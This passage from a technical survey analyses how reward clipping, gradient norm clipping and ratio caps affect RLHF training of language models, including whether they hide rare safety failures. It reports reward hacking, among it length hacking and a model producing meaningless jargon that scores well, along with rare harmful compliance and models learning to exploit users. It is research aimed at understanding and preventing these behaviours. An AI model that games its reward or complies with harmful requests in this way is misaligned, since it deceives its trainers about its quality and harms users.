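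Suppose, for example, that the starting model produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These responses each score more than t, so they add at least 10 to the average score.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Added to average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | At least 10 | 0.15 |
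| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | At least 10 | 0.0024 |

By choosing rarer and more extreme errors, the policy keeps the whole gain with less and less KL divergence. But if the tail is exponential, so that the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same strategy at t = 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 10, and raising t further doesn't reduce it.

A ceiling on the reward removes the incentive to produce rare responses with extreme scores. If no response can score more than 5, these responses add at most 0.05 to the average in the first row and 0.0005 in the second. The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues argue that squashing only the average reward doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can still reach a high average through rare, enormous scores.

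Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. In one test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Another test searched for token sequences that the model overrated. The highest-scoring one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. An ordinary search can't cover every possible sequence, so heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart remain possible, but no one has observed catastrophic Goodhart in these models.

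Reward hacking can also happen when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. The proof that optimisation leads to good outcomes in that case assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate this assumption. If the responses that the reward model overrates also tend to be bad, pursuing high scores will make the model worse even when no score is extreme.

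### Bounded rewards in RLHF experiments

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared several ways of transforming the reward. Their own method, PAR, subtracts the score of a reference response and applies a sigmoid. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the trained models against the model from before reinforcement learning. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass over the data.

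| Reward | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Hard clip, one running deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, relative to reference scores | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
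| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

When training used the raw score, the reward kept rising while the responses became useless. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, produced a string of technical-sounding words with almost no meaning.

The hard clip failed as badly as no clip, probably because its limits moved. If the policy starts scoring 5 where it used to score 1, the running mean rises and raises the clip's ceiling, so the policy can keep gaining from the same error. When Fu and colleagues instead used a fixed ceiling, replacing every score above 5 with 5, hacking fell substantially, and lower ceilings reduced it further. The hard clip's failure is therefore weak evidence against clipping in general.

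PAR's advantage may not come entirely from its shape. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so it shrinks differences in reward by a factor of at least four. All the methods appear to have used the same KL coefficient of 0.005, so the shrinking makes the KL penalty relatively stronger for PAR. Min-max rescaling, the other transform that worked well, also squeezes rewards into a range of 1. In a separate test on raw scores, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 was enough to improve the win rate. An experiment that adjusted the penalty to match each transform would show how much the bound contributes.

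The figures also come from the end of training, when hacking was at its worst. Fu and colleagues say that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run and mainly kept the model good for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. In a second pass over the data, performance began to decline with the minimum-maximum method but held up with PAR.

They repeated the comparison of PAR and raw scores on HH-RLHF with four base models. Under PPO with raw scores, Gemma2-9B collapsed after about 2,600 steps and its win rate fell to zero, but it remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the PAR comparisons for Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

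GRPO benefited less from the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of about 84% against 81% for PAR. This supports the researchers' view that large rewards cause much of their harm by disrupting PPO's value network, which GRPO doesn't have. But on Llama3.1-8B, GRPO with raw scores still fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward rose, while PAR ended near 62%. Group normalisation limits the size of the advantage but doesn't cap the reward. A response that exploits the reward model slightly more than the others in its group always gets a positive advantage, however high all their scores are. A sigmoid doesn't fully solve this under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that the sigmoid leaves.

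### How much tuning a reward clip needs

*ODIN* (2024) reached a more cautious conclusion about fixed clips. It studied length hacking, where a model learns to write longer responses because the reward model gives them higher scores. The researchers plotted a judge's score against response length for each PPO setting, and counted a setting as better only if it won more comparisons at the same length.

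Clipping rewards to between −c and c helped for some values of c, but only after tuning. With ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no value network, a limit of c = 1 could hinder learning because the policy gained nothing from producing better responses once they had reached the limit. Without reward clipping, a smaller ratio clip in PPO improved the score by about 2.5 points, but with reward clipping, the best ratio clip became hard to determine and the strength of the KL penalty hardly mattered.

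The researchers preferred to repair the reward. They trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. This removed the need for reward clipping in their experiments. The result did not hold in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, where a model trained with this kind of reward finished with a win rate of 0.0% and the longest responses of all. A reward model can still have other flaws after a known one is removed, and the policy may exploit them.

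In a third experiment, the clipping range hardly mattered. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second model to distinguish good reasoning from bad and used its output to compute the reward. If it gives a token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). This is unbounded as D approaches 0 or 1, so they clip it. They tested six clipping settings on Llama3.2-3B and measured how often its first answer to a GSM8K problem was correct.

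| Permitted range | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No clip | 58% |

These ranges differ greatly in what they discard. A limit of 1 corresponds to D = 0.73, so it treats a mildly plausible token and a near-certain one as equal. A limit of 10 corresponds to D = 0.99995 and should rarely apply. Yet the loosest clip had the lowest accuracy, 6 points below no clipping, which suggests that chance differences between training runs explain much of the variation. Fanconi and colleagues call clipping a secondary design choice in their setup.

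The setup may have reduced the effect of clipping, because it already stabilised training with a KL penalty, a replay buffer and extra updates for the reward model. GRPO then normalised the average reward of each response within its group, which cancels any overall change of scale. The experiment tested one small model on school mathematics, with rewards learned from worked solutions rather than human preferences, so it can't show that clipping is unimportant in RLHF.

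### Severe case or scoring error?

Whether a bound on rewards does more good than harm depends on whether the extreme scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent whose reward is its profit from trading shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the extreme values are accurate. If they were clipped, the agent would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the bounds. Clipping would also discard the size of a penalty that a developer set deliberately, such as −1,000 for deleting a user's files.

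Clipping a preference model's scores may destroy less information about severity than it seems to, because the comparisons used to fit the model recorded little of it. These models usually assume that the probability of people preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. A gap of 6 therefore means that people would choose the better response 99.75% of the time, and a gap of 60 means that they practically always would. Neither gap measures how much harm the worse response would do. If everyone dislikes both, a curt reply can score as low as a dangerous one. Once the gap between two responses is large, widening it barely improves the fit, so very large gaps come mostly from extrapolation or from chains of comparisons with smaller gaps.

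There is more reason to distrust high scores than low ones, because training favours responses that score well, including those the reward model overrates. It moves away from low-scoring responses, so it does not select for errors among them. Measurements by Fu and colleagues support the part of this argument about high scores. The reward model's implied probability that a response beats the reference matched the judge's verdict fairly well up to about 0.8, then became unreliable. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 above the reference, so scores became unreliable well before they were extreme.

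This suggests limiting high rewards but not low ones. The heavy-tail proof concerns errors that make scores too high, and the fixed limit of 5 that reduced hacking applied only at the top. The log-sigmoid also limits only high scores, and it did far better than raw scores, though it still finished slightly below the model from before reinforcement learning. A lower limit is still useful in PPO, where one hugely negative reward can disrupt the value network. Low scores can also be wrong. If the reward model gives −60 to a harmless but unusual response, training without a lower limit will strongly discourage that response.

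Comparing several reward models can help to tell errors from real extremes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single formula that covers several such methods. Its pessimistic version replaces the score r with

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E averages over the plausible scores, for example those of different reward models, and a smaller β makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose β is 1 and four out of five models give a response a score of 2. If the fifth gives it 20, the plain average is 5.6 but the formula returns 2.2, so one model's enthusiasm counts for almost nothing. If the fifth gives it −60, the formula returns about −58, so a single severe warning survives almost intact. A hard clip at ±5 would have turned that warning into −5 before averaging. Pessimism does have a cost when the lone low score is the mistake, and it offers no protection against an error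 that all five models share.

The order of operations still matters with GRPO. Even if a trainer leaves low scores unbounded and combines several reward models carefully, dividing by the group's standard deviation afterwards can erase the size of a penalty. In a group of 16 where the other 15 responses have equal, higher scores, a response scoring −58 gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as one scoring −1.

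## What does gradient norm clipping take away?

Some trainers neither clip rewards nor divide them by the group's standard deviation, so a severe penalty can reach the gradient at full strength. The trainer may still weaken it there with gradient norm clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c:

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) g

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared components.

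The effect of gradient norm clipping depends on whether the trainer clips before or after averaging. Language model trainers normally average the gradients over the mini-batch and clip the result. The update keeps its direction, but with a threshold of 1, a batch with a gradient of length 10 gets no more influence than one with a gradient of length 1. Other methods clip each example's gradient before averaging. This shrinks only the long gradients, so the average can point in a different direction. The main use of per-example clipping is differentially private training, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data.

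### A rare example and the size of its batch

In an invented model with a single parameter, every gradient is a number. Ninety-nine examples have a gradient of +0.1 and one has −20, so the mean is −0.101. Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length of 1 turns the −20 into −1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean becomes +0.089, which has the opposite sign, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

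If the trainer averages all hundred examples first, the gradient has a length of only 0.101, which is below the clipping threshold. But if it makes a separate update for each example, clipping the batch is the same as clipping the example, and the bias comes back. The table shows the average update for batch sizes in between, with the gradients held fixed as the parameter moves.

| Examples per batch | Average update, no clip | Average update, clip at 1 |
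|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.101 | +0.089 |
| 5 | −0.101 | +0.045 |
| 10 | −0.101 | −0.010 |
| 20 | −0.101 | −0.101 |
| 100 | −0.101 | −0.101 |

Clipping after averaging is harmless here only when the batch is large enough to dilute the rare example, as batches in language model training usually are. With 512 responses and a threshold of 1, a single response would need a gradient norm above about 512 to trigger the clip by itself.

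How much clipping shrinks a response's contribution also depends on the other responses in the batch. Suppose the clipping threshold is 1, and a rare response adds 0.5 to the batch gradient in one direction while the rest of the batch adds 10 at right angles to it. Clipping scales the whole gradient down about tenfold, so the rare response's contribution falls to 0.05. If the rest of the batch had added only 0.5, the norm would have been below the threshold and clipping would have left the contribution unchanged.

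Convergence proofs for clipped training mostly avoid this bias by letting the threshold grow, so that clipping becomes rarer over time. Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, point out that practitioners instead use small, constant thresholds. In their language modelling experiments, clipping became more frequent until it affected every step. Every update then has the same length, which amounts to a different algorithm, normalised gradient descent. With one example per step, the invented case would give 99 steps of +1 and one of −1, so each example would count equally, whatever the size of its gradient.

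Hübler and his co-authors also show how batch size limits the damage. Their bound on the remaining gradient includes a noise term proportional to

σ / B^((p−1)/p)

where B is the batch size, σ is the scale of the noise, and p (above 1 and at most 2) is lower when extreme gradients are more common. At p = 2, halving this term takes a batch four times as large. At p = 1.5 it takes one eight times as large. With neither larger batches nor momentum, normalised descent can stall while the true gradient is still about as large as the noise.

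### What Adam changes

All of this assumes that the update is proportional to the gradient, but most language model trainers use Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average b² of their squares, and moves the parameter by an amount proportional to m/b. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves m/b unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the clip already acts at every step, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.1 should therefore make almost no difference, because the update depends on how long each batch's gradient is relative to the others, and those ratios stay the same.

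Suppose a parameter's gradient has been +0.1 for a long time and is then −20 for one step. Without Adam, the −20 moves the parameter 200 times as far as an ordinary step, and clipping at 1 reduces this to 10 times, a 95% reduction. With Adam at its default settings (0.9 for the average of gradients, 0.999 for the average of squares), the −20 moves the parameter as far as about 31 ordinary steps unclipped and 9.5 clipped, including what momentum carries into later steps. Clipping therefore removes about 70% of the rare gradient's effect when Adam is used.

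Clipping also protects later learning. An unclipped gradient of −20 raises b from 0.1 to 0.64, so ordinary gradients afterwards move the parameter only about 16% as far as before. A thousand steps later, they still move it only about 25% as far, and many reinforcement learning runs on language models are over by then. With clipping, b rises only to 0.105, and ordinary steps shrink by about 5%.

Adam shrinks its steps after a large gradient, but Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* that this isn't enough when the gradient noise is heavy-tailed. They construct a simple problem on which the number of steps Adam needs to keep its chance of failure below δ grows as a power of 1/δ. With clipping, a version of Adam that uses one scale for the whole gradient needs a number of steps that grows only with powers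 of log(1/δ). They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, on two supervised language tasks, and Adam did significantly better with clipping when the noise was heavy-tailed.

### Where PPO's extreme gradients come from

Whether clipping discards noise or information depends on what makes a gradient large. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) studied this on eight simulated robotics tasks in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* and found that PPO's gradients became more heavy-tailed during training.

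On the first update of each batch, when every probability ratio is 1, the extreme gradients came entirely from the advantages. When Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, the heavy tail disappeared. Nearly all the extreme advantages were negative, and the researchers attribute them to a value network that overrated bad actions. On later updates, the probability ratios also produced extreme gradients.

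These extremes hurt performance. When the researchers limited large negative advantages, using a threshold tuned for each task, the agent improved on five of the eight tasks. When they turned off PPO's clips and made 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of 10, which gave the ratios more room to spread, performance got worse.

Garg and colleagues then replaced three clips (the ratio clip, a similar clip on the value network's loss, and gradient norm clipping) with one robust estimator. It splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block, and takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. On seven of the eight tasks, this nearly matched the performance of PPO with all its clips. They conclude that the clips help mainly by countering heavy tails.

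The same estimator would discard the rare example in the invented case. Ten blocks of ten give nine averages of +0.1 and one of −1.91, so their median is +0.1, whereas per-example clipping at least counted the −20 as −1. The estimator's success on robots suggests the policy there could do without most of its extreme gradients, which is plausible if many came from a value network's mistakes.

GRPO has no value network, and dividing by the group's standard deviation bounds its advantages, so it mostly lacks the main source of extreme gradients on the first update. Large probability ratios can still cause them, especially in bad responses, where PPO's clip sets no upper limit on the ratio. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) identifies these ratios as a major cause of gradient spikes when training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. Capping them at 4 made training much more stable.

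### Small groups in private training

The clearest evidence that clipping can hurt a minority comes from private training of classifiers. The standard method clips each example's gradient at a threshold C, averages the results, and adds random noise whose size is proportional to C. In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that models trained this way lost more accuracy on underrepresented groups. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the noise.

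Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, isolated the effect of clipping from that of noise by adding no noise. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after removing many of the 8s. To separate clipping's error in direction from its error in length, they trained one model with steps in the unclipped gradient's direction but of the clipped gradient's length, and another with the clipped direction and the unclipped length.

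| Error left in the update | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Errors in the gradient's direction did more damage than errors in its length, and most of that damage was to the 8s. A different learning rate can compensate for a wrong length, but a wrong direction pushes the model the same way at every step, so the error accumulates.

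Noise works differently. In the analysis that Esipova and colleagues build on, its expected cost to a group in one step is

(η²/2) · Tr(H) · C²σ²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the noise multiplier, and Tr(H) measures how sharply the group's loss curves. The noise harms groups with sharply curved losses more, but it averages to zero, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps.

A group doesn't have to be small to be harmed. Later researchers found counterexamples to the idea that imbalance alone is responsible, and linked the harm to groups with large gradients. Small groups may often have large gradients because the model fits them poorly. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) attributes the losses of underrepresented and complex classes to both clipping and noise. Its remedy adjusts each group's contribution according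 to how much clipping has biased it, which requires group labels. Esipova and colleagues avoid needing labels by adapting an existing algorithm that preserves the gradient's direction.

*Privacy at a Price* (2024), however, found that with a smaller clipping threshold, the same accuracy gap appeared only at a stricter privacy level. This is probably because halving the threshold, C, also halves the noise. If noise causes most of the harm, a minority can gain more from less noisy updates than it loses to tighter clipping. To keep the threshold from falling too far, *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a lower limit on a threshold that adjusts itself during training, which improved results for the worst-served class.

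These findings don't transfer directly to the norm clip in language model training, which acts on the averaged gradient and can't change its direction. They are more relevant to the ratio clip and truncated importance weights. Both reduce the contribution of some tokens or responses before averaging, so they can change the direction of the update, as per-example clipping does.

### Repairing the bias with error feedback

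Per-example clipping can stop training completely, not just slow it down. *Clip21* (Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which two computers hold different data and each sends a clipped gradient to be averaged. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the gradients are 101 and −1, so the true average is 50. Clipping at 1 turns them into 1 and −1, which cancel, so the parameter never moves.

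Their remedy is error feedback. Each computer keeps a running estimate v of its own gradient a, and at every round it clips only the difference between them:

v(new) = v(old) + clip(a − v(old))

Whatever clipping removes in one round remains in the difference, so it can be added in a later round. In the invented case of a hundred examples, suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the threshold is 1. The estimates for the ordinary examples reach +0.1 in the first round, while the estimate for the rare one falls by 1 each round until it reaches −20 in round 20. The average estimate is a misleading +0.089 after the first round, turns negative in round 10 and is exactly −0.101 from round 20 onwards.

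In real training the gradients change after every step, so the estimates have to keep adjusting. Khirirat and colleagues prove that the method still converges at the same rate as gradient descent without clipping if the loss is smooth.

Error feedback is poorly suited to reinforcement learning on language models. It requires storing a gradient for every participant, and the same participants have to come back. Each stored gradient is as large as the model, and when training samples fresh responses for each batch, a rare response may never appear again. Error feedback is more practical across a few large data sources, such as separate collections of prompts, than across single responses.

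### Ablations in language model training

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolate gradient norm clipping in language model reinforcement learning. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) report the most direct one in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They used PPO to train a model to answer questions with a search tool over up to three turns, both with and without gradient clipping. Without clipping, the model collapsed shortly after reaching its best performance. Clipping delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

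Their failed run with Qwen2.5-7B suggests why clipping only delayed the collapse. Between about steps 250 and 300, the value network's advantages became erratic and the model stopped making valid search calls. The gradient then exploded. Clipping can soften the explosion, but the model still learns from bad data.

Their own version of PPO stayed stable with or without gradient clipping, but it has another limit on the update, so this result doesn't show that a trainer can do without any limit. The method measures the length of the gradient that the ratio clip removed and, if that length exceeds 1, divides the remaining update by it. A batch therefore counts for less when the ratio clip discards a lot of its gradient. That may be sensible when the discarded tokens are unreliable, but it also shrinks the contribution of everything else in the batch.

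*INTELLECT-2* reports similar experience without a controlled comparison. Gradient norms rose gradually during training, faster in larger models, and the growth often came before a collapse. Clipping thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1, far below the common default of 1, delayed the instability without noticeably slowing learning, and the final run used 0.1. If the optimiser was Adam or something like it, and most gradients were already over the threshold, the low setting would have slowed learning very little, for the reason given earlier.

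Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, object that clipping shrinks a bad update without changing its direction. They give the KL penalty as an example. Its gradient contains the logarithm of the current policy's probability divided by the original model's, which grows without limit as the original model's probability approaches zero. A few tokens to which the original model gave almost no probability could then dominate the batch, and they would still determine the update's direction after clipping.

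Their alternative uses the model's last layer to predict which tokens would shift the policy or the objective too sharply, and drops those tokens before the update. On mathematics, with a learning rate five times the standard one and batches a twelfth of the size, GRPO collapsed while this method stayed stable. It dropped fewer than 8% of tokens and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO at standard settings. The gain is large, but the method again masks extreme cases, and the 8% figure doesn't show what kinds of tokens it removed.

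*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) multiplied the advantages in DAPO by random noise, which changed the size of the updates but not what the ratio clip discarded. The final result was no worse, which the paper takes as evidence that magnitude isn't the main cause of poor convergence. This is only partly reassuring for norm clipping, because random rescaling affects every kind of response equally and averages out, whereas the norm clip always shrinks the batches with the largest gradients.

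### One threshold for the whole model

The usual clip computes one gradient norm over all the model's parameters, so one unstable component can shrink the updates to every other. *AGGC* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives each type of component its own limits, based on the recent size of its gradients. Three small models trained this way were 0 to 2.2 points more accurate on GSM8K than with ordinary GRPO, and 0.3 to 1.2 points more accurate on MATH. The method also enlarges unusually small gradients and tightens its limits over time, so separating the components may account for only part of these modest gains.

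Evidence from outside reinforcement learning on language models supports the basic concern. In pre-training, *AdaGC* (2025) compared adaptive clipping with one threshold for the whole model against adaptive clipping with a separate threshold for each block of parameters. The loss spiked once with the single threshold and never with separate ones, although the final losses differed by only 0.25%. Fixed thresholds for each block noticeably slowed learning, so clipping each block separately isn't an improvement in itself.

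*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) studied a model trained first on images and then on recordings of an agent's behaviour. Two sets of parameters in the first layer accounted for most of the gradient norm. Without clipping, the model predicted the recorded actions more accurately, but it still performed very poorly at the task throughout the ten epochs tested.

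### Mislabelled and poisoned examples

If the −20 in the invented case came from a wrong label, clipping gives the better result. The other 99 examples average +0.1, and the clipped mean of +0.089 is much closer to that than the unclipped mean of −0.101. Per-example clipping at 1 limits each of the hundred examples to a contribution of at most 0.01 to the average.

Clipping after averaging gives a weaker guarantee. If the bad example had a gradient of −2,000, the batch mean would be −19.9, and clipping would shrink it to −1. The update would still go in the bad example's direction, and ten times as far as an ordinary update. Clipping limits the harm from that one step but doesn't restore the influence of the other 99 examples.

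There is little direct experimental support. Khirirat and colleagues mention that other researchers use clipping to defend distributed training against malicious participants, but don't study such attacks themselves. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* says that clipping may make ordinary training more robust to outliers, but argues that people in a minority group are not outliers. Clipping depends only on the length of a gradient, so it can't distinguish between the two.

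Clipping can also miss poisoned data. If an attacker controls 20 of the hundred examples and gives each a gradient of −0.5, the mean falls from +0.1 to −0.02, so its sign flips again. Clipping at length 1 changes nothing here, whether it is applied before averaging or after.

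## Could these bounds hide a rare safety failure, and how would a team see it?

The bounds cannot distinguish errors from rare events that matter, and in safety training the most important of these events are severe failures. Even an ordinary model can have very rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a small test can miss failures that appear once a model handles billions of requests.

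Suppose a model complies with dangerous requests once in 10,000 responses and refuses the rest of the time. Its developers train it further on such requests with GRPO, in batches of 64 prompts with 16 responses each. These numbers are invented.

### Failures that training never samples

If one response in 10,000 fails, a group of 16 responses contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.16%. The other 99.84% of groups contain no information about the failure for the bounds to remove. A batch of 1,024 responses includes a failure about 10% of the time, and a run of 500 batches produces about 51 failures.

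The same overall failure rate can hide large differences between prompts. If the failure occurs on only 1% of prompts, but in 1% of the responses to those prompts, a group of responses to one of them has a 15% chance of containing the failure. A team that could identify these prompts would get much more signal by using them more often.

When no response in a group fails, every response gets the same safety reward, so the advantages depend only on the other rewards. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for accuracy. If all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, a small extra reward for length determines the advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences in length. A model could spend nearly all of its safety training learning to write shorter refusals.

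If a failure is never sampled, training at least can't reward it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that earlier safety training protects a model partly by making harmful responses too unlikely to be sampled and reinforced. In one of its test environments, two base models without safety training learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models the same size as the base models showed little or no such behaviour.

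### One sampled failure, step by step

Suppose a group does contain a failure. If the reward model doesn't detect the harm, the response may get a positive advantage. The bounds then protect the model by limiting how strongly it learns to comply. The case is more worrying when the reward model scores the failure correctly. For example, the failure might get a reward of −1,000 and the other 15 responses 0.

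A reward clip at ±5 turns −1,000 into −5. Under GRPO, the advantage is −3.87 with or without the clip. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the clip greatly reduces the size of the negative advantage.

To see when the gradient norm clip takes effect, suppose the threshold is 1, each unit of advantage adds 0.005 to the batch gradient in one direction, and the rest of the batch adds 0.5 at right angles to it.

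| Setting | Failure's advantage | Its share of the gradient before norm clipping | After norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without a reward clip | −3.87 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Mean subtracted only, rewards clipped at ±5 | −4.69 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Mean subtracted only, no reward clip | −937.5 | 4.69 | 0.99 |

Normalisation limits the failure's contribution in the first row, the reward clip in the second and the norm clip in the third. The norm clip removes almost 80% of that contribution, but the remainder is still about 50 times as large as under GRPO. The clip also shrinks the contribution of the rest of that batch from 0.5 to 0.11. Removing the reward clip to preserve severity therefore reduces how much the model learns from the other 1,023 responses.

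If the model has changed since it produced a response, capping or masking by importance weight can weaken the correction of a harmful answer while that answer is becoming more common. A harmful answer usually starts with a token that the model rarely chooses there, such as "Sure" in place of a refusal. Suppose "Sure" had probability 0.0001 when the model sampled it, and training on other data has since raised this to 0.0005. Its importance weight is the new probability divided by the old one, which is 5. A cap of 2 leaves 40% of the update that would make "Sure" less likely, and masking the token removes that update entirely.

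Filters on whole responses can discard the failure. In his guide to verl's corrections, Li recommends masking responses when the mismatch is severe and the high-weight ones are probably garbage. A genuine failure with a high weight would be masked too. The guide also gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical limits on the geometric mean of a response's token weights. If one token has a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, the mean is 1.008 in a response of 200 tokens, so the filter drops it. In a response of 2,000 tokens the mean is only 1.0008, so the filter keeps it. This filter avoids the usual bias against long responses, but it can discard a short harmful answer because of a single token.

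SWIFT offers another optional mask, taken from DeepSeek-V3.2, that applies only to responses with negative advantages, so it could drop a failure but never a success. It drops a response if the average log-probability of its tokens has fallen by more than a set amount since sampling. But a change in only the opening token barely affects that average. Halving that token's probability in a 200-token response lowers the average log-probability by 0.0035.

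If the trainer makes several updates per batch, the ratio clip's lower limit of 0.8 removes the gradient on "Sure" once that token's probability has fallen by a fifth.

How much this slows learning depends on how often the failure appears. Suppose the failure depends entirely on that one token, and what the model learns about it on one prompt carries over fully to all the others. If the clip were an exact cap, each sampled failure could cut the failure rate by at most 20%, so a tenfold reduction would take 11 failures. Because failures become rarer as the rate falls, the model would need to produce about 426,000 responses, or 416 batches. If there were no clip and each failure halved the rate, four failures would be enough, which would take about 150,000 responses, or 146 batches.

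In this example, the clip makes the correction take nearly three times as long. But with or without the clip, nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the next failure to appear.

### Evidence on rare harms

No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of these bounds on rare safety failures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues from the algorithm's design, not from measurements, that PPO gives no hard safety guarantee, because clipping controls the ratios of sampled actions and doesn't enforce safety constraints. The closest experiments concern missing contrast, average harm and the worst few percent of responses.

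Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied the opposite problem, where the safe response is the rare one. If p is the chance of a safe response, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The variance of a 0-or-1 safety reward is close to zero when the model is nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe. In one experiment that trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with such a reward, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. GRPO gives every response in those groups an advantage of zero, as it does when all eight are safe. Loosening the ratio clip can't help, because these groups have no reward gradient to restore.

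On difficult prompts, unsafe responses also became more varied during training. The explanation is that when the advantages vanish, only the KL penalty and any bonus for entropy still affect the policy. If all the responses within reach are unsafe, these two terms move their probabilities towards

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

where π_ref is the starting model and the two λs are the strengths of the penalty and the bonus. With equal strengths, α is one half, so two unsafe responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy that helps a model find new solutions in mathematics may here only help it to find new ways of being unsafe.

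The researchers' remedy, Beacon, adds written examples of safe responses and also changes the rewards, the selection of responses and the KL penalty. On Qwen3-8B, the average error across four tests, three of harmful responses and one of needless refusals, was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after GRPO and 1.9% after Beacon. This is good evidence that missing examples were a large part of the problem. But the failures were common ones, and Beacon didn't work by changing the ratio clip.

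Graded rewards avoid the zero advantage but can create a worse problem by reinforcing bad responses. If 15 responses score −1,000 and one scores −10, GRPO gives the last an advantage of +3.87 and trains the model to produce more like it. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prevent this by comparing each reward with the group's mean or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 0, the response at −10 would get a negative advantage. They tested the method on models that judge solutions in mathematics and programming, not on safety, and it generalised better than GRPO to the subject the model hadn't trained on.

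### Training on the worst outcomes

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which a rare failure hardly affects. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 once in 10,000 responses lowers the average by only 0.1. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α }

Here Z is the reward and η acts as the threshold below which an outcome counts as one of the worst. In the example, CVaR is −1 for the worst 10% of responses and −1,000 for the worst 0.01%.

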